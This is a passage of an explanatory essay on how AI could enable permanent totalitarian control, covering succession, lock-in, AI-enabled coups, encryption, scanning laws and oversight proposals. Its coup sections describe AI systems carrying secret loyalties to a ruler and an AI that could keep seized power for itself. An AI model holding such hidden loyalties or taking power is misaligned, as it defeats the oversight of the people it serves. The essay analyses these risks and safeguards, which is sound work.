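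|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% | about 130 years |
| 75% accurate | 3.6% | 16% | about 380 years |
| 99% accurate | 0.1% | 95% | about 12,400 years |

A detector no better than today's would nearly triple the life of a typical regime. Making control nearly permanent would take something like the 99% detector, and it would have to stay that accurate against ambitious people with decades to practise beating it. A test can also detect only the views a candidate already holds. For example, it is still unclear what Gorbachev intended in 1985, but if he became more radical only after taking office, he could have passed a perfect test honestly. The regime could retest its leader every year, but whoever ran the test would then have power over the leader.

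Longer lives would help more than a 75% detector. If each leader ruled for 200 years, there would be only five successions in 1,000 years, and 59% of regimes would survive them without any test. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. Some rulers have tried to extend their lives. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an analysis by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, repeats William MacAskill's account of Kim Il-Sung receiving blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and of Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spending millions on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

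Caplan also suggests drugs that make people docile without making them less productive, and genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the party. A more ambitious regime might breed loyal citizens. Political attitudes are partly heritable, but an inherited tendency doesn't reliably predict what a particular official will do, so genetic tests would probably make many more mistakes than Caplan's scenario allows for.

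### Caplan's 5%

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He also says how certain conditions would change this figure.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
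| The number of countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Political unification changes Caplan's estimate by a factor of 250, while control of the screening technology changes it by a factor of about three. So for him, the technologies matter much less than whether any independent countries remain.

The numbers do not quite fit what he writes elsewhere in the chapter. If the risk is 25% when only one country is left, the chance of ending up with one country can be at most 20%, because a quarter of 20% is already his total risk of 5%. But he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" meant 60%, the total risk would be at least 15%. He may be imagining a world government whose members still count as separate countries, but then it is unclear which of his conditions would apply.

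Caplan advises being wary of uniting the world against catastrophes, since unification might be the greater threat. This is almost the reverse of the lesson usually drawn from the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. But he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over this danger, and that anyone frightened by the chapter was taking him too seriously.

One of his arguments also gives a reason why a totalitarian world government might not last. He cites George Orwell's idea that hostile totalitarian states help keep one another in power, because an external enemy keeps the ruling party fervent. A world government would have no such enemy. An Econlib reader argued similarly in 2005 that would-be despots need a foreign threat to justify extraordinary powers. But rulers can invent internal enemies, as Stalin did, so the lack of a foreign one would probably not protect anybody for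 long.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Caplan wrote before anyone could seriously plan to run a state with AI. Better sensors and lie detectors help a ruler find disloyal people, but sufficiently capable AI would let the ruler do without them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a country has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse, as Romania's army did in 1989. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group could seize or keep power with very little help. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes:

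- A head of government or company openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into AI systems, which then spread through the army and the civil service.
- A few people get sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Obedient machines would make the poor accuracy of lie detectors matter much less, because a ruler with a machine army would not need to find out which generals would refuse to fire on a crowd. They would also remove the main constraint on surveillance states, which still depend on officers to make arrests. Desk work is likely to be automated first, because reading files and writing reports doesn't require a body, while searching a flat or holding a street does.

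A ruler with an army of machines would still depend on the engineers who train, repair and update them. There might be only a few hundred engineers, who would be easier to watch and to pay well than hundreds of thousands of soldiers. But each engineer could do far more harm than a disloyal soldier, because one hidden instruction in an update could turn the whole army against the ruler. A foreign power that hacked the system might also capture the army intact.

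The ruler could also hand the maintenance to AI, but then no human could check it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. A cautious ruler would have good reason to hesitate, but rulers who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

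The same tools could protect a free government. Surveillance that identifies dissidents can also identify officers planning a coup or terrorists building a biological weapon. Reliable lie detection would let a parliament check whether generals, ministers and the heads of AI companies had put secret loyalties into the systems they control. The effect of lie detection depends on who has to take the test. A ruler who can test everyone else without being tested gains power, while a law that required leaders to be tested first would limit theirs. Since leaders decide who gets tested, they seem more likely to exempt themselves than to go first, unless somebody makes the rules before the technology works.

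### Goals that never change

Obedient machines would protect a ruler from coups but not from death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could also stop death from limiting a ruler's control. They argue that people could use AGI to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values and build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

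Such an institution would have to preserve the information, carry out the original intentions, and prevent anything from disrupting it. Copying makes preserving the information fairly easy. Suppose each copy of the instructions has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and every year the institution restores all its copies to the majority version. A single copy has an even chance of being corrupted within 69 years. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted in a given year is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is less than one in 2 billion.

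The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A hacker who reached one copy might reach them all, and a mistake in the original instructions would be in every copy.

Carrying out the intentions is harder, because the world changes. A rule about newspapers has to be applied to technologies that nobody had thought of when the ruler wrote it. An AI could keep learning without changing its goals if they are separate from the rest of its thinking. Otherwise, a century of experience might alter them, as experience alters a person's. The institution could keep replacing its AI systems with copies of the original, but each copy would have to learn what had happened since, and some of that learning might be what changed its predecessor's goals.

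To prevent disruption, the institution would need unchallenged power and would have to be spread widely enough to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues list several past causes of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favour new values. The first two closely match Caplan's account. The third adds a difficulty for a permanent regime, because such changes could arise even if every leader stayed loyal.

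The claim is about what would be feasible with a technology that meets the definition of AGI, so past politics can neither confirm nor refute it. Some people who take the idea seriously have had doubts about it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of a series that depended on it, and calls the original treatment "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 report makes the argument in much more detail, but there is still no experimental support for the steps about interpretation and disruption, even over a decade.

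### Three steps and three probabilities

According to 80,000 Hours, stable totalitarianism could ruin humanity's future only if a totalitarian regime arose, dominated all or much of the world, and entrenched itself indefinitely.

Some future government will probably be totalitarian, which is the first step towards permanent control. The research institute V-Dem classes about half the world's countries as autocracies, and a fifth as "closed" ones, where people cannot vote for their leaders or legislators, though most of these are far from totalitarian.

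Domination is much harder. At their peaks, the British Empire held about 25% of the world's land and people, and the Mongols about 20% of the land and 30% of the people. In the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist regimes, which were by then divided among themselves. A regime with much better AI than its rivals might go further, and the threat of force might be enough. It could also take over a great power or an international institution from within.

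Caplan argues that modern communications make it very implausible that the first country to make a technological breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough to dominate the world. Whether he is right depends on how fast the technology advances. A six-month lead would matter little if rivals could copy the leader's machine before it changed the balance of power, but it might be decisive if AI compressed decades of weapons research into those months.

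To last, the regime would have to overcome foreign competition, internal resistance and the succession problem. 80,000 Hours thinks AI might help it overcome foreign competition through military superiority, resistance through surveillance and lie detection, and the succession problem through an AI with fixed goals.

Its rough estimate for the next century or so uses different factors from the three steps. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

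$$0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.003125$$

This is about 0.3%, or 1 in 320. The page's figure of 1 in 330 differs because of rounding. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The next table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31% | 1 in 320 |
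| Technology certainly makes entrenchment possible | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| Somebody certainly tries | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| Attempts succeed 50% of the time | 3.1% | 1 in 32 |
| Attempts succeed 0.5% of the time | 0.03% | 1 in 3,200 |
| All three probabilities double | 2.5% | 1 in 40 |
| All three probabilities halve | 0.04% | 1 in 2,560 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but the first two can rise at most fourfold, while the third could rise twentyfold. The third also has the least evidence behind it. The 25% estimate for an attempt looks low given how many rulers have tried to stay in power for life, but the attempt has to come from someone who also controls the leading technology, and there may be only a few such people.

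This estimate is closer to Caplan's than it looks, because a 5% risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century. The two estimates cover slightly different events, since Caplan counts a world government that lasts 1,000 years and 80,000 Hours counts entrenchment with no end date. An older version of the 80,000 Hours page put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than Caplan did, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually.

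Neither figure comes from data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step in a chain of this kind does not support the whole chain. Good evidence that face recognition reduces unrest might justify raising the first probability slightly, but it has almost no bearing on whether a regime could defeat every rival.

### Mistakes, heirs and the length of forever

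Dictatorships tend to make bad decisions, and a permanent dictatorship would have a very long time to make a fatal mistake. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and error reinforce each other. Repression makes the ruler safer today but makes losing power later worse for the ruler, who therefore values loyalty in subordinates over competence and makes worse decisions. Caplan gives the example of Stalin ignoring overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and adds that people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news.

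AI advisers might break this cycle by being both loyal and competent. They would still need accurate information, which frightened people do not supply. A world government would also have no foreign enemy to exploit its blunders, so it might survive mistakes that would have brought down Hitler. It would still be vulnerable to epidemics, crop failures and accidents with its own weapons.

Rulers' descendants may not share their aims either. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an online essay, argues that chance inheritance, bad marriages and genetic drift almost always disrupt a dynasty's plans within a few generations, and that natural selection would eventually change the psychology of rulers and subjects alike. Selection offers little comfort because it would take thousands of generations, or tens of thousands of years. The argument about heirs is stronger,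 and history offers plenty of examples. Neither argument applies to a regime run by unchanging AI systems, as the essay acknowledges.

A regime could also ruin the future without being permanent. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted on the older 80,000 Hours page, argues that a dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe if humanity is much more likely to collapse afterwards than to recover. By that standard, a tyranny that lasted until an asteroid or a plague destroyed it would be as bad as a permanent one.

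### Power that concentrates without a coup

In most of these scenarios, a dictator sets out to control everyone. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, described a less dramatic possibility to the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. In her scenario, AI gradually takes over most paid work, so people can no longer strike or threaten to leave. Governments get their revenue from AI companies and depend less on taxpayers, as in some oil-rich autocracies. Elections continue, but biased AI systems help choose the candidates, who compete by offering more generous handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else believes.

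In this scenario, the public has lost its power to obstruct, so its rulers have less reason to find out what it thinks and don't need lie detectors or a secret police force. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a similar outcome in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as an unlikely but extreme risk.

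The obvious objection is that nearly everyone would lose, including many people who are now rich and powerful, so they should unite to stop it. Hadshar accepts this as the best argument against her view. She replies that events may move too fast for human institutions to respond, that people may not notice or may be busy with a war or mass unemployment, and that the winners could afford to make potential opponents comfortable. Speed seems the most important of these, because given a few decades, voters whose votes still counted could tax the companies or break them up.

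Such an arrangement could last because no rival would remain to outcompete it. If several powers survived, they might instead use AI to enforce a deal dividing the world's resources among them forever. Hadshar says it is unclear whether such a binding agreement will ever be technically possible. The deal would not create a single decision-maker unless the system enforcing it became one.

Dependence on AI does not by itself make a loss of power permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki call the loss permanent only when people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A society that can still replace its AI systems, or vote to take decisions away from them, keeps control even though AI does the work. Hadshar also thinks AI might help large numbers of people coordinate much faster than they can now, which would make a majority harder to ignore.

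## What works against central control: encryption and law

People who want to resist a ruler have to talk to one another, and encryption can keep the ruler from listening. Bostrom thought in 2005 that greater use of cryptography might make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong centralised control. His remark does not apply to a world order that states join by agreement.

### How end-to-end encryption works

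With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot hand over the text, even under a court order, because it has never had the key.

Two phones can agree on a key even if somebody records everything they send. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 2 and 29. Ann's phone picks a secret number, 8, raises 2 to that power, divides by 29 and sends the remainder, 24. Ben's phone does the same with its own secret, 5, and sends 3. Each phone then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same remainder:

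$$3^8 \equiv 24^5 \equiv 7 \pmod{29}$$

The key is 7, which neither phone sent. An eavesdropper who saw 24 and 3 would have to work out one of the secrets. That is easy with numbers this small but impractical with numbers hundreds of digits long, unless the eavesdropper has a large quantum computer or a mathematical shortcut.

The calculation does not prove that the number Ann's phone received came from Ben. If the messaging company secretly passed on a number from the police instead, the police could read everything. In 2018 two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a similar method, in which a company would silently add an investigator to a chat. Apps such as Signal let users compare codes to detect a false number, but probably few people do.

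### What it leaves visible

Encryption hides what people say but not the fact that they are talking. Phone companies know roughly where each phone is, and the messaging company may know who contacts whom and when. If 40 factory workers started messaging the same person in the week before a strike, police with those records would know whom to arrest without reading the messages.

Some messaging apps keep less information about their users than others. Signal stores little more than when an account was created and when it last connected. But no app can hide a phone's location from the network it uses, and in Xinjiang just having an encrypted app could make a person a suspect.

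A state can also get around encryption by hacking a phone and reading messages after the phone has unscrambled them. In 2016 the New York Times reported that the Israeli spyware company NSO Group charged governments $650,000 to hack ten phones, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. At $65,000 each, hacking 16 million phones would cost about $1 trillion, whereas a language model could read everything their owners said in a year for about $128 million. Even a rich state cannot afford to hack everyone, so encryption still protects people the state has not yet noticed, though it gives little protection to a dissident already identified. AI that finds flaws in phones could lower the price of hacking, but phone makers could use the same AI to fix those flaws.

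Client-side scanning would require far fewer resources. An app checks each message on the phone, before encrypting it or after decrypting it. The app can reduce each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of known illegal pictures. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, as saying that this matching is effective and preserves privacy. It also cites security researchers who argued in 2021 that scanning on the phone amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

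The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Matching may be very good at finding abuse images on a list, but it would be just as good at finding protest leaflets, so privacy would depend on who controlled the list.

### Scanning and access laws in late 2026

In the European Union, companies may scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse but do not have to. The previous rules expired on 3 April 2026, and the new interim rules run until 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". France accepted the text but said in a statement released by the Council of the EU (2026) that it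 regretted the text did not deal adequately with access to data.

Permanent rules have been much harder to agree on. The European Commission's 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages, but negotiators had provisionally excluded them by late November 2026. The European Parliament also wanted searches to target specific users and require prior approval, while at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and signs of grooming.

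Then a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, removed the explicit protection for encryption. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The talks ended without agreement in December, so the interim rules still apply (Lekander, 2026, *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*). The exclusion has survived pressure from governments, but it needs renewing in 2028.

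Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the government serve a company with a "technical capability notice", an order to keep the ability to help investigators. The government used this power against Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts cloud backups with keys held only on users' devices. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025 after receiving a notice. The government argues that judges should be able to authorise searches online, as they can for a criminal's home or parcel.

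For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. The judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed it in November 2026. According to their judgment, the US Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data, but weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful.

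One secret order was thus enough to take a form of encryption away from a whole country, but users elsewhere could still turn it on in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Much of the pressure on Britain also came from another government. A singleton would face neither check, because no users or governments would be outside its control.

The United States has no general law requiring messaging companies to be able to read their users' messages. A 1994 wiretapping law makes phone companies help with interception but does not require them to decrypt messages when they lack the key. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order forcing Apple to write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case after someone else unlocked it. After Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies in 2024, officials advised people to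 use encrypted apps. Banks, companies and officials need encryption too, and their self-interest may protect it better than the law does.

A determined ruler could still keep strong encryption for the state and deny it to citizens, without breaking any codes. China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to help the authorities with decryption, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* explains. Russia blocked Signal in 2024, and since September 2025 it has required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app.

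### The cryptography results of November and December 2026

A ruler who could break the encryption would not need to change the law. A large quantum computer could break the key-agreement methods most widely used until recently, including full-sized versions of the toy example. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Two of its standards, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, hide secrets in high-dimensional grids called lattices.

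In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by one of its AI models, on some problems of the kind underlying both standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of experts, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. It would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computing and are still far beyond practical reach.

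The result means that increasing $n$, which measures the size of part of the lattice, would add much less protection than cryptographers had believed. If an attack takes $2^n$ operations, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the number of operations from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. If it takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ operations, the same doubling raises the number only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. The number of operations in the new attack grows more like the second formula, although other factors make the actual number enormous.

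The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will threaten systems in use. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because breaking the old systems would take a far smaller quantum computer, and it advises combining methods that rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to switch faster. Anthropic was more cautious about the long term, saying the results lowered its confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but offer attackers fewer openings.

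Outsiders know much less about a second set of discoveries. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The government has not said which systems are affected. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the National Security Agency (NSA) has since halted the companies' AI research into cryptography and proposed rules for future work.

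Keeping an encryption flaw secret while people replace the weak system is sensible, but the same secrecy would let an agency read other people's messages until somebody else found the flaw. If only a few companies have AI good enough to find such flaws, a government that controls those companies could know about them long before anyone else. So far there is no public evidence that any government has used the new discoveries this way.

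Messages sent today may also become readable later. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Let $x$ be the number of years a message must stay secret, $y$ the years it takes to switch to safe encryption and $z$ the years until somebody can break the old kind. Some messages will be exposed too early if

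$$x + y > z$$

If dissidents need 30 years of secrecy and switching to new encryption takes five years, they are safe only if the old encryption stays unbroken for 35 years. Under a permanent regime, they might need secrecy for the rest of their lives.

AI cannot make every code breakable, however. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a message is perfectly secret if the sender combines it with a random key that is as long as the message and never uses the key again. At 16,000 words a day, a person produces about 35 megabytes of text a year, so a 64-gigabyte memory card could hold enough random numbers to encrypt about 1,800 years of it. Two people using this method would have to exchange copies of the card beforehand and keep the state out of their devices, because a police state is more likely to get their messages by searching their homes than by breaking the code.

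### The EU's AI Act

Law can also restrict the tools directly. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk.

| Use | Rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Ban where they seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Open persuasion remains legal |
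| Social scoring | Ban where scores lead to unjustified treatment or treatment in an unrelated context | Scoring for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Ban, with exceptions for finding certain victims, stopping imminent threats and tracing suspects in serious crimes | Searches of recorded video, which face lighter rules |
| Lie detectors used by police or border officials | High-risk duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight | No general ban |

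The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for lie detectors and most other high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A system like iBorderCtrl could legally return to Europe's borders if its makers met the duties and other laws allowed it.

Police who want to use live face recognition under one of the exceptions need a national law that permits it and, normally, approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act's largest gap is that it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ruler afraid of a coup would naturally describe the search for plotters as a national security matter. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent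 its own authorities can be fined.

In an early test of the Act, Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that allowed bans on Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended them. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated the Act. A march in Budapest that June drew a huge crowd despite a police ban, and the police later said they would not punish ordinary participants. The size of the crowd probably restrained the police more than the Act did, since the Act had not stopped parliament from passing the law.

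### Data for sale

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and its privacy protections have a gap that matters for data fusion. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. But apps also collect location data and sell it to data brokers, and federal agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant to buy data that is for sale to anyone.

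In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. That month Congress did bar brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Montana restricted purchases by its own state agencies in 2025, but a state cannot set rules for the FBI.

European law limits the sale of personal data by requiring companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, before they pass it on. But enforcement is patchy. In 2024, for example, a broker gave German journalists 3.6 billion phone locations as a free sample.

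A warrant rule works best when the police want to use the evidence in court, where a judge can exclude it. It is weaker against an agency that works in secret. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress then ended it. The law eventually restrained the government, but that took a leak and a government that obeyed its courts.

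### What AI companies allow

An AI company can write limits on the use of its models into its contracts, and in early 2026 Anthropic tested whether a government would accept such limits. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

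In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data bought from brokers. Buying such data is often lawful, so a contract that allowed every lawful use would let an agency feed the data it bought to a language model and build files on millions of people.

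Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can say no despite serious consequences, but the government quickly found another supplier. The government could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where no company could cut it off. Even a company with strict terms may be unable to check how officials use its model. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data.

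### Proposals for governments' own use of AI

Forethought is mainly concerned that outside checks on the military, intelligence agencies and police are already weak. Much of these institutions' work is secret, and legislators often lack the access and expertise to supervise it. AI could weaken these checks further by replacing officials who might refuse an order.

Some of the proposals would restrict what the systems can do. Law-following AI would refuse illegal instructions, even from a senior official. Autonomous weapons could require permission from several people, work only in certain places, or limit how much force one person can command. A departmental directive currently governs these weapons in the United States, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Forethought therefore wants rules in statute, and suggests attaching them to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress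 has to pass every year.

Other proposals would make abuse easier to discover. Agencies would have to keep logs of their AI use as federal records. Software would report suspicious behaviour by AI systems to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers in secret agencies could speak to Congress. AI may be easier to audit than human officials, because it leaves records that another AI can check. Outside government, watchdogs could track purchases and file freedom-of-information requests. AI researchers could also jointly refuse to work on certain uses.

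These rules have not been tested against a government determined to break them. A president could order staff to switch off the logs, classify the reports or replace a law-following model with an obedient one. The rules would still help if enough officials, judges and legislators treated such an order as a warning and acted before the replacement was ready. South Korea's experience is somewhat encouraging. When its president declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders refused orders, and legislators got into the parliament building and voted the decree down within hours.

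Forethought is unsure how much difference civil society can make, especially where the work is classified. It expects privacy tools to help mainly when checks on power erode slowly, and not at all against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons.
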